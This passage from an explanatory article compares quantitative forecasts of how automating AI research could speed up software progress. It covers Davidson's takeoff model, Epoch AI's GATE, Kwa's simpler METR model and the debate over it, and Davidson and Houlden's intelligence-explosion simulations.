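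A speedup of 1.5x is also near the point where AI overtakes hiring as the main source of growth in research input. In a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, research input is L^(1 − f) × C^f, where L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks automated. AI therefore contributes f times the growth rate of effective compute to the growth of research input. Davidson takes effective compute to grow at 100% a year and human input at 25%, so AI contributes more growth than hiring once it has automated 25% of tasks. With bottlenecks, he thinks the figure is nearer 35%.

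The technical account includes another takeoff measure, the period from when AI doubles cognitive output to when AI increases it tenfold. Both thresholds refer to labour uplift. With the two-thirds exponent, a 2x uplift in AI research would speed up progress by about 1.6x, and a 10x uplift by about 4.6x.

### The approach to full automation

The simulations also show how fast software improves in the years before AI can do every cognitive task in the economy. The last column compares each pace with the pace ten years before full automation.

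| Years before full automation | Median time for software to double in efficiency | Relative pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 1x |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4x |
| 1 | 0.2 years | about 15x |

If the pace rises smoothly between these points, software progress reaches 1.5x about four years before full automation, 3x a little less than two years before, and 10x a little more than one year before. Going from 3x to 10x takes about eight months.

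These figures compare progress with a past pace, so they include the effect of growth in the number of human researchers as well as the help from AI. An AI R&D progress multiplier could be higher or lower than these figures.

Davidson offers a back-of-the-envelope calculation of how fast AI software would improve once AI can do everything. If 20,000 good researchers double the software's efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by then, and so will take 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computers used for a fairly small training run of human-level AI could run 100 million AI researchers. These figures imply a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson says roughly a month. Even a month would be 24 times as fast as two years.

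That estimate assumes the AIs don't have to wait for experiments. Davidson acknowledges that experiments could become the bottleneck at such speeds, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett base much of their case against fast feedback on this constraint. Davidson's model does reserve a fixed share of software research for experiment compute, which AI labour can't replace. For hardware research, where the equivalent constraint is physical equipment, his "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without more equipment would speed up progress by about 100x.

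Davidson also leaves out any delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. This hardly matters at 1.5x. But if software efficiency normally doubles every year, it would double about every five weeks at 10x, and a company would struggle to train and release new models quickly enough to benefit from each improvement.

### What newer data change

The dates in Davidson's model are outdated. The online version's central run put full automation at about 2040, and the median across his 10,000 simulations was 2043. In the central run, the effective compute of the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that it was growing about 12-fold a year, as training runs used four to five times as much computing each year and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Putting these trends into the model moves full automation to late 2034.

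The other important input is how much AI can already do. If late-2024 systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, measuring the remaining distance from there makes the compute needed for full automation about 5,000 times smaller than Davidson's best guess. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028.

The 2.5% figure is a judgement, and anything from 1% to 10% is defensible. Varying it along with the trends gives dates from the end of 2026 to the mid-2030s, with a mean of 2030. The earliest date is based on the assumption that the AI of 2024 could already do 10% of AI research. That date is almost certainly wrong, since only weeks of 2026 remain.

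In the central case, AI can do 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all by the end of 2028. Combined with the curve through Davidson's guesses, that schedule gives a 1.5x speedup in spring 2027, 3x in early 2028 and 10x in autumn 2028. These dates are no more reliable than the 2.5% starting point, but the spacing between them is informative. The 10x speedup follows 3x by about half a year, much as in the original simulations.

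Most of the acceleration comes at the very end. With the newer inputs, software becomes 1 million to 10 million times as efficient in the two years around full automation. At a normal rate of three-fold a year, this would take 13 to 15 years, so software progress averages about 7x its normal speed over the two years. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 10 billion in the same period, and three quarters of that growth, counted in factors of ten, comes in the second year. Overall AI progress runs at about 2.3x its recent speed (12-fold growth a year) in the year before full automation and about 7x in the year after.

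A lower compute requirement also shortens takeoff. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement 100,000 times lower, the time from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. For AI research tasks, it fell only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

### How long a high speedup can last

Once AI does all the research, the returns to software research (r) determine whether progress keeps accelerating. Davidson's best guess for r is 1.25. He started from image recognition, where algorithms had become about 52% more efficient each year while research spending grew by 20%, which implies an r of about 2.5. He then halved this, because image recognition gives researchers unusually clear feedback and progress towards human-level AI is probably slower. His simulations use values from 0.8 to 5, so software progress accelerates in only some of them. He thinks acceleration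 is more likely than not, and he later studied the question in a separate model of software alone.

An r of 1.25 is only slightly above the threshold of 1, and Davidson's model, like Forethought's, lowers r to zero as software approaches an assumed limit. Each tenfold gain lowers r by the same amount, so r drops below 1 after a fifth of the tenfold gains available before the limit. If software could improve 10,000-fold in total, r would drop below 1 after a gain of only about 6-fold. If it could improve a trillion-fold, that would happen after about 250-fold. With the lower limit, software progress might become unable to accelerate without more chips before AI had automated software research. Progress could still speed up for a while if the supply of chips grew quickly enough.

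The limit also caps how long any speedup can last. The table shows how long software could keep improving at each pace before reaching the limit, assuming its efficiency normally triples each year.

| Remaining gains in software efficiency | At 1.5x | At 3x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| Trillion-fold | 17 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |

These are maximums, because r would fall and progress would slow well before the limit was reached. With a 10,000-fold limit, a 10x speedup would last only months. That could still be enough to transform AI, since Davidson expects superintelligence within a year of AI being able to do every cognitive task. He acknowledges that this part of the analysis is weak and says he concentrated on the transition to human-level AI rather than its aftermath.

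### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a second model of this kind, *GATE* (2025). It is an integrated assessment model, like those climate economists use to connect emissions, temperatures and economic growth. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub describes its three parts. The first tracks improvements in AI hardware and software, the second links effective compute to the share of work that AI can do, and the third is a growth model that calculates how much to invest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that GATE and Davidson's model both estimate the compute needed for human-level AI from Ajeya Cotra's earlier comparisons with the human brain.

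The models differ mainly in how they treat investment. Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, both before and after the world wakes up to AI's potential, and calls these assumptions "hacky". In GATE, a single decision-maker representing the whole economy chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips and research, so the pace of research depends on whether faster progress would repay its cost.

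With its default settings, GATE predicts trillions of dollars of investment in AI infrastructure, economic growth of around 30% a year, and full automation within decades. Epoch AI has also run a version in which investors are uncertain, workers take time to change jobs, and AI developers don't capture all the benefits of their work. Epoch AI says no single model could include every bottleneck, but it ended up thinking that explosive growth was possible in more scenarios than it had expected.

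In Davidson's model, economic growth of 30% a year, about ten times the world's usual rate, would not by itself make AI research 10x faster. Software efficiency grows 1.25 times as fast as cumulative research spending. If that spending rises by 30% a year along with the economy, software improves by roughly a third a year, about the pace Davidson expected from human investment alone.

A lasting 3x speedup over that pace would require research spending to double every year, and 10x would require it to grow about 12-fold a year. Starting from the $20 billion a year that Davidson cites for AI software research, 12-fold growth would push spending above world economic output in less than four years. More spending could fund a brief period at 10x, but sustaining it would require AI labour that grows with effective compute.

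## Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model of task automation

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa presented a simpler model than Davidson's in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Both models are based on the share of tasks that AI can do. In Kwa's, software progress speeds up by 1.5x when AI automates 87% of tasks. Davidson's guesses imply that automating about 30% of research tasks would speed up AI research by the same factor.

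Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, which reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. It covers only AI research, so it leaves out feedback from a growing economy. It also treats coding and research taste as one kind of work, so it can't distinguish a superhuman coder (SC) from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Kwa intends it to forecast roughly when such systems will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards.

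### How the model works

The model uses the growth equation that most takeoff models share, with one change to the labour term:

pace of software progress = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Here L is human labour only, C is all computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa writes the labour exponent as α and the compute exponent as ζ.

As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't yet do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay the rest. The labour uplift is therefore 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law.

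A second equation determines f:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. f follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. It rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and then more and more slowly towards 100%, which it never reaches.

The left side of this equation equals the labour uplift minus 1, so this quantity doubles at regular intervals if effective compute grows at a steady rate.

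### The multiples as shares of tasks

The table shows how much automation each multiple requires, first if it measures labour uplift and then if it measures the pace of software progress with compute unchanged. Under Kwa's ranges, the labour exponent is between about 0.1 and 0.35, with a midpoint near 0.2.

| Multiple | Tasks automated, as a labour uplift | As a pace of software progress, exponent 0.2 | Exponent 0.35 | Exponent 0.1 |
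|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 33% | 87% | 69% | 98% |
| 3x | 67% | 99.6% | 96% | 99.998% |
| 10x | 90% | 99.999% | 99.9% | all but one part in 10 billion |

At an exponent of 0.2, a company needs 243 times its human labour to speed up research 3x, so people can do at most 1/243 of the work. For a 10x speedup, they can do at most 1/100,000. Nobody could measure automation that precisely, so the 10x figure mostly shows that adding parallel labour speeds up research very little in this model.

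Kwa puts f at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x. At an exponent of 0.2, software progress would have been only 6% to 15% faster than without AI.

In Kwa's model, 99% automation, the milestone in the note's title, gives a pace of only 2.5x, while AI 2027 assigns 25x to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Much of the gap arises because a SAR thinks faster than people and has better research taste, whereas Kwa's automation only frees people to concentrate on the remaining tasks. Davidson also gets more from automation than Kwa does, because he uses a labour exponent of about two thirds and assumes that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human work.

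### Parameters and assumptions

Kwa describes the values below as "basically educated guesses", which he took from other forecasting models and from asking around.

| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
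| Sum of the two exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growing difficulty of improvements (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour (L) | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The range for 1/v means that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

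The original note lists three deliberately conservative assumptions. One is to leave out the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that AI can complete. The AI Futures Model allows the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, and Kwa objects that this setting alone can move the model's date for an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. He instead starts from software that improves 5-fold a year. The other two assumptions are that AI never automates all of AI research, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. METR (2026) revised the text a day later, dropping the time-horizon assumption from the list but keeping the same equations.

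Some of Kwa's other choices favour fast progress. His equation lets abundant labour make up for scarce compute without limit, while the AI Futures Model makes it harder to substitute one for the other. Kwa argues that this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period. One reader reran Kwa's model with a stricter compute bottleneck, which delayed automation by perhaps two years.

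### Results

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Research output is the combined effect of labour and compute, before the equation allows for improvements getting harder to find. Most of its growth comes from compute, so it isn't a measure of the speedup from AI. With every range at its midpoint, output rises about 650-fold from January 2026 to the start of 2035. Growth in computing power accounts for a factor of about 120, automation for about 3.2, and hiring for about 1.7. Yearly growth in software efficiency still falls, from 5-fold at the start to a little under 3-fold at the end, because the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the extra research.

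The same midpoints give rough dates for the multiples. Labour uplift passes 3x in mid-2027 and 10x in 2029, and automation reaches 99% in mid-2032, close to Kwa's median. Automation raises software progress to 1.5x its no-AI pace in autumn 2028, 3x in 2033 and 10x only in the 2040s, which is too far ahead to rely much on the input trends.

In METR's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends most on β (how quickly improvements get harder) and 1/v (how slowly automation proceeds). Neither easily pushes the date beyond 2036 alone. The median stays at 2034 with β at 0.9, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 for the date to pass 2036. Labour's share of the exponents has little effect on the date, because labour and compute both grow quickly, but it strongly affects the speedup at a given level of automation, as the table of multiples shows.

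Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But the forecast depends heavily on the S-curve. The reader who tested the compute bottleneck also switched off software progress, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 on compute growth alone. If the last parts of research are harder to automate than the curve implies, the dates could be far too early.

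### Why the model has no runaway point

In Kwa's equations, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises effective compute by 1%. That raises the labour uplift by v × f percent and the pace of research by α × v × f percent. But the growing difficulty of research lowers the pace by β percent, so without more people or chips, progress accelerates only if α × v × f is greater than β.

This never happens within Kwa's ranges, because α × v is at most about 0.23, f is always below 1, and β is at least 0.3. At the midpoints of the ranges, the two sides of the comparison are 0.07 and 0.65.

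The feedback strengthens smoothly as the labour uplift grows, so no speedup multiple marks a threshold. It has a third of its maximum strength at an uplift of 1.5x, two thirds at 3x, and nine tenths at 10x. Even at its maximum, the feedback is too weak to make progress run away.

The original note said that faster-than-exponential growth was "impossible" unless the inputs grew that fast too. The revised version says only that growth "happens to be subexponential" given certain parameter choices. The revision is correct, because slightly more optimistic values would produce faster-than-exponential growth. If β were 0.2, and α and v were at the top of their ranges, such growth would start at 86% automation, a labour uplift of 7x.

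Allowing full automation would not change the result much. If AI did all the research, the returns to software research (r) would equal α/β, which is about a third at the midpoints of their ranges. It would exceed 1 only if α were near the top of its range and β near the bottom.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for a wider family of models. It estimates that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reported uplift puts the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That is also too little for a runaway, but the feedback is already at about 60% of the required strength, whereas at Kwa's midpoints it never exceeds about 11% of that strength. The paper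 also finds that the feedback has been strengthening, so Kwa's ranges may understate it.

### Lifland's objections

Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, welcomed a model based on uplift but doubted that uplift gives much tighter forecasts than time horizons do. He argued that forecasters have very little evidence about present uplift and no good reason to be sure that automation follows an S-curve. He also found the forecast of 99% automation before 2040 in Kwa's model "implausibly confident".

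Kwa largely agreed about confidence. He said his overall view was definitely more uncertain than the model's output, and that he had no well-considered probabilities. But he didn't think a modeller should artificially widen the ranges to match a more uncertain overall view, since the mismatch may come from things the model leaves out.

On measurement, Kwa replied that even rough guesses about uplift are evidence against very late dates. If AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later (a labour uplift of 1.6x), then automation must be rising quickly. He calculated that an AC would arrive before about 2045 if automation continued at that rate.

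Kwa took the 1.6x from the AI Futures Model's website, but Lifland replied that it was out of date and should have been 1.8x. If automation follows the S-curve at a steady rate from 20% in January 2025, a figure of 1.6x in January 2026 implies 95% automation at the end of 2029, and 1.8x implies autumn 2028. The correction supports Kwa's case against late dates, but it also supports Lifland's complaint, because changing a number nobody had measured by 0.2 moves the forecast by more than a year.

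The two agreed that uplift might become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project has since come to prefer coding uplift for forecasting an AC, partly because it is less uncertain about how much uplift an AC would give than about how long a time horizon one would need.

Kwa's later estimate is hard to reconcile with his model. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated from an eightfold rise in the code merged by Anthropic's contributors that coding agents had the same effect as making its researchers work about 2.5 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, making a workforce 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to making it about 6 times as large. In Kwa's February model, that corresponds to AI doing 84% of the tasks, a level the model doesn't reach until mid-2028 at the midpoints. Either automation at Anthropic was about two years ahead of the model, or the amount of code overstated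 its value. Kwa accepts that AI may write longer code for the same purpose and that some of the extra code may be barely useful. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

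## Models of software progress after full research automation

Forethought's models begin at full research automation, where the feedback is strongest, whereas in Kwa's model AI never does all of the research and the feedback stays weak. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines whether progress would speed up after full automation without new chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Davidson and Houlden published four months later, estimates how fast progress would become and how long it would last.

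Davidson and Houlden use the growth equation with compute held constant. Their simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. They assume that a doubling has recently taken three months. Full automation divides that time by an initial speedup, and after that:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the labour exponent, and r, the returns to software research, falls to zero as software approaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing four numbers at random from these ranges:

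| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is measured relative to the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024. If improvements have become harder to find since 2024, AI 2027's multiplier for the same company would be higher.

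### Where the median of 8x comes from

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of how much full automation would speed up software progress. Most come from the surveys and calculations that AI 2027 also used.

| Method | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' direct estimates | 10x |
| The same researchers' estimates of separate gains, multiplied together | 28x |
| AI 2027's calculation from how much scarce compute slows each researcher | 21x |
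| AI 2027's list of specific gains | 5x for a superhuman coder, 417x for a superhuman AI researcher |
| The growth equation | 15x |

The 15x depends on treating the number of AI researchers and their speed separately. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and compute matter equally to research, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. For researchers working in parallel, they multiply this by 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort, giving an exponent of 0.3. Having 30 times as many researchers therefore speeds up software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8x. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no extra duplication, so it contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5x. Multiplying the two gives 15x, about twice the 7.7x from counting all the labour as extra researchers.

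The four methods that give a figure for full automation itself all give at least 10x, with a geometric mean of about 17x. Davidson and Houlden still chose a median of 8x, because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time research is fully automated. The reason is sound, but they chose the size of the reduction by judgement. The estimates are also less independent than they look in the table. Two come from the same five people, and the 21x figure leaves out AI 2027's later adjustment for the lost diversity of copied researchers, which would cut that figure roughly in half.

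### How likely each speedup is

The initial speedup is log-uniformly distributed between 2x and 32x, so a speedup between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x. The probability that the speedup is below x is ln(x/2) / ln(16).

| Initial speedup of software progress | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Below 2x | 0% |
| 2x to 3x | 15% |
| 3x to 10x | 43% |
| Above 10x | 42% |

A 1.5x speedup is below the whole range. With 900 times the labour, even the lowest labour exponent in Kwa's range, 0.1, would make software progress about 2x as fast. A speedup of only 1.5x would imply an exponent of about 0.06. So on Forethought's assumptions, a company at 1.5x still has much of its research left to automate.

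A 3x speedup from full automation would be disappointing but possible. A 10x speedup is harder to interpret because it is close to the middle of the distribution. A company might reach 10x by automating all its research and getting slightly more than the median benefit, or it might reach 10x while humans still do essential work. Davidson and Houlden note that if full automation would bring a 30x speedup, earlier systems may already have brought 10x.

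The simulation draws the initial speedup and the labour exponent independently, but the growth equation connects them, since a low exponent means that extra labour achieves little both at the start and later. Some runs therefore combine a 32x initial speedup with an exponent of 0.15, at which 900 times as many researchers would give a speedup of less than 3x.

### The estimate of r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how quickly software has improved and how quickly research effort has grown. The best data Forethought found come from an Epoch AI study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate was that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for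 each doubling of research effort.

Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 | Data |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Data from small experiments and studies of human productivity, combined by judgement |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
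| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 | A comparison of two measurements |
| Returns fall as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 | A trend combined with a guess about the limits of software |

The first adjustment accounts for the fact that efficiency is only part of what makes better software useful. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. A company that becomes twice as efficient at training can use the gain to train a more capable model, which may help research more than running twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency counts as about 1.7 doublings of software, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson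 and Houlden use 2.

This choice also affects the estimated doubling time. They estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months once later improvements are included, and they shorten this to three months to account for the gain in capability. If they have overestimated that gain, r is too high and software has also been doubling more slowly than they assume.

Davidson's median assumptions imply that ten times the effective training compute makes AI researchers work about 4 times as fast. When he later recalculated this from AI 2027's survey on research talent, he got only 2.2x. He thought the discrepancy might mean he had given too much weight to capability, although the lower figure oddly implies that doubling effective training compute would be worth less than doubling the number of copies.

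The second adjustment covers fine-tuning, prompting and the software built around a model. Its factor of 1.45 is not based on direct measurement. Without this factor, the remaining steps would lower r to about 0.8, and progress would slow after full automation.

The next two reductions account for compute being held fixed. Past researchers could run more experiments each year, so human effort may explain less of the progress they made. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point, that r is lower when only labour grows than when data and compute grow too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if AI labour is a poor substitute for compute, the condition becomes far stricter than r above 1.

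Larger computers also gave researchers new places to look for easy improvements. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to a 16-month doubling time from OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of performance. The two studies cover different years, so the ratio may reflect more than the effect of scale. But a reduction has other support. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Such gains would be much harder to repeat on a fixed stock of chips. The same article also calls some analyses of a software intelligence explosion too conservative.

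For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches them. Software would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030, covering three of those ten orders of magnitude and lowering r by 30%, from 1.7 to about 1.2.

If Davidson and Houlden had kept only the steps based on measurements, r would be about 1.6. But the measurements are imprecise: Epoch AI's 90% interval for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4, or roughly 0.7 to 2.1 after the same adjustments. The simulation's range is wider, from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58% of it (on a log scale) lies above 1.

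Estimates of r also vary widely in other fields. Eth and Davidson list central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, they roughly calculate an r of about 4 by dividing the median algorithm type's 28% annual improvement by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of programmers. They put r for AI software at 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for frozen compute. They gave a 30% to 60% probability of a software intelligence explosion under frozen compute.

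*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Counting authors is a crude measure of research, and a worse one if something other than researchers' ideas drove the progress. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software. When a reader objected that AI researchers can't discover a second internet, Davidson agreed that the model's treatment of data was one of its biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to produce new training material themselves, and the past relationship between researchers and progress may be a poor guide to how well they could do that.

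A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gives efficiency and capability separate returns instead of first converting capability into extra copies. It then combines these returns into a single value, r*, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. Each 1% increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, changes the pace of progress by (r* − 1)%. The same relationship holds in Forethought's equation, so its median of 1.2 means that 1% more cumulative research speeds up progress by only 0.2%.

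### Why a 10x speedup can lead either way

Suppose a company has automated all its research and software progress runs at 10x, so software doubles about every nine days. The labour exponent is 0.3, and for simplicity r stays constant.

If r is 2.5, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the one before. After five or six of these doublings, the pace of software progress has doubled to 20x, which takes a little under six weeks. The next doubling of the pace takes half as long. If software had no limit, the pace in the equation would become infinite in 11 weeks.

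If r is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the pace halves after five doublings. Software progress slows to 5x after two months, 2.5x after six months and 1.4x after a year. The company still makes three and a half years of software progress in that year. With compute frozen, this equals less than two years of overall AI progress.

A company that starts at 3x with r at 2.5 would overtake this 10x company in under three months. Both would then be at about 4.3x, with the first speeding up and the second slowing down. In the model, doubling the initial speedup makes everything happen twice as fast, but it does not affect whether progress accelerates or how much software improves before progress fades.

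Eth and Davidson's examples show sharper slowdowns and accelerations because they leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to a labour exponent of 1. They start with software doubling every month, which is 3x the baseline pace in Davidson and Houlden. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the fifth takes 100 days, which is slower than the recent pace. At an exponent of 0.3, each doubling would take only 9% longer, and software progress would average about 2.1x the baseline pace over the first year, roughly matching a normal year of overall AI progress without any new chips. The lower exponent also weakens acceleration. With r at 3, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last instead of 37%.

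### Three or ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden report their results as years of overall AI progress, at the recent rate, compressed into one year or four months. If compute is frozen, software's average speedup must be twice the overall speedup.

| Progress achieved | Average pace of overall AI progress | Average pace of software progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 3x | 6x | 57% |
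| At least 10 years in one year | 10x | 20x | 18% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 9x | 18x | 41% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 30x | 60x | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden recommend taking at most one digit seriously, which makes the two main results about 60% and 20%. The 3x and 10x here are yearly averages of overall progress, so they are much harder to reach than initial software speedups of the same size. A software speedup that stayed at 10x would produce five years of overall progress in a year, which is enough for the 3x result but only half of what the 10x result requires.

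Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Three years of progress amounts to a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

A simple calculation also gives the 60% figure. If r were exactly 1, a company would need an initial speedup of at least 6x to make three years of progress in one, and the distribution puts 60% of cases above 6x. In the actual simulation, r raises the pace in some runs and lowers it in others, with little net effect on the probability.

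Fitting ten years of progress into one depends more on r and on the limits of software. One reader tested this by changing the inputs. With no limit on software, the probability rose to about 60%, close to the chance that r starts above 1. With r starting at its maximum of 3.6, the probability was also about 60%, which is the chance that software has at least ten years of progress left. When r kept its initial value until software reached the limit, the probability was 33%, roughly the chance that both conditions hold. The default simulation gives a lower probability because r declines from the start. At the median values, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, which is less than two years of overall progress.

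Thirty years of progress in one year would exceed even the most distant limit in the simulation, so Davidson and Houlden expect it only after a fundamentally new approach to AI.

They also compared their results with AI 2027, whose median forecast they translate into about ten years of overall progress in 13 months. In their own model, the probability of an explosion faster than that is roughly 20%. The comparison is very rough because it requires guessing how many years of ordinary progress separate a superhuman coder from superintelligence.

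Leaving out new chips makes the results conservative. Asked about this, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He doubted that the extra compute would add much to the total, since progress slows fairly soon once r falls below 1. He guessed that the full year might contain about 11 years of progress instead of 10.

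### How far software could improve

To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI with the brain. They estimate that a person's learning up to about age 30 takes 10^24 computations, and they assume that training the AI that automates research takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

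They then list ways to improve on human learning. These are their guesses for how much each might multiply efficiency:

| Possible improvement | Gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning devoted to relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
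| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to nearly 10^4 and the high ends to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. Including the distance to human learning gives a total of 10^6 to 10^16. The 6 to 16 years are the time needed to gain that much if effective compute increases tenfold per year.

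One reader objected that hardly anything supports these ranges. The reader saw no reason in the argument why better teaching material couldn't help by a factor of 3 million instead of 300, and noted that known physical laws permit far larger gains. The reader also worried that a long paper with a simulation would make the forecast seem better supported than it is.

Davidson accepted much of this. He called the estimates of the limits especially speculative and agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess several of the figures. But he maintained that the exercise was informative, because the list of possible gains could have been short and the gap between AI and human learning could have been much larger or smaller. He also argued that a precise model lets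 critics put in their own numbers.

He himself raised the upper bound on improvement beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. This criticism therefore does little to weaken the 60% estimate for three years of progress, but the 20% estimate for ten years could easily be too low.

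It could also be too high. The simulation lowers r evenly until the limit, so an r that starts high stays above 1 for most of the distance. Davidson thinks r might fall below 1 after only a few tenfold improvements, even if the limit is far away. For example, the discoveries that don't need very large experiments could run out.

### Retraining and a gradual start

Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants of the simulation, one of which accounts for the time it takes to train new models. Training a leading model can take months, but a company could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute.

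In this variant, each doubling of the pace requires halving the training time, which takes one extra doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one year and a 19% chance of fitting in ten. Retraining weakens the acceleration, but it makes the slowdown milder when r is below 1, because the company can let training runs grow longer again.

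Eth and Davidson had reached a similar view with simpler arithmetic. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they fit into 20 months. So retraining probably delays an explosion without preventing one, as long as r stays above 1 after accounting for the resources needed to speed up training.

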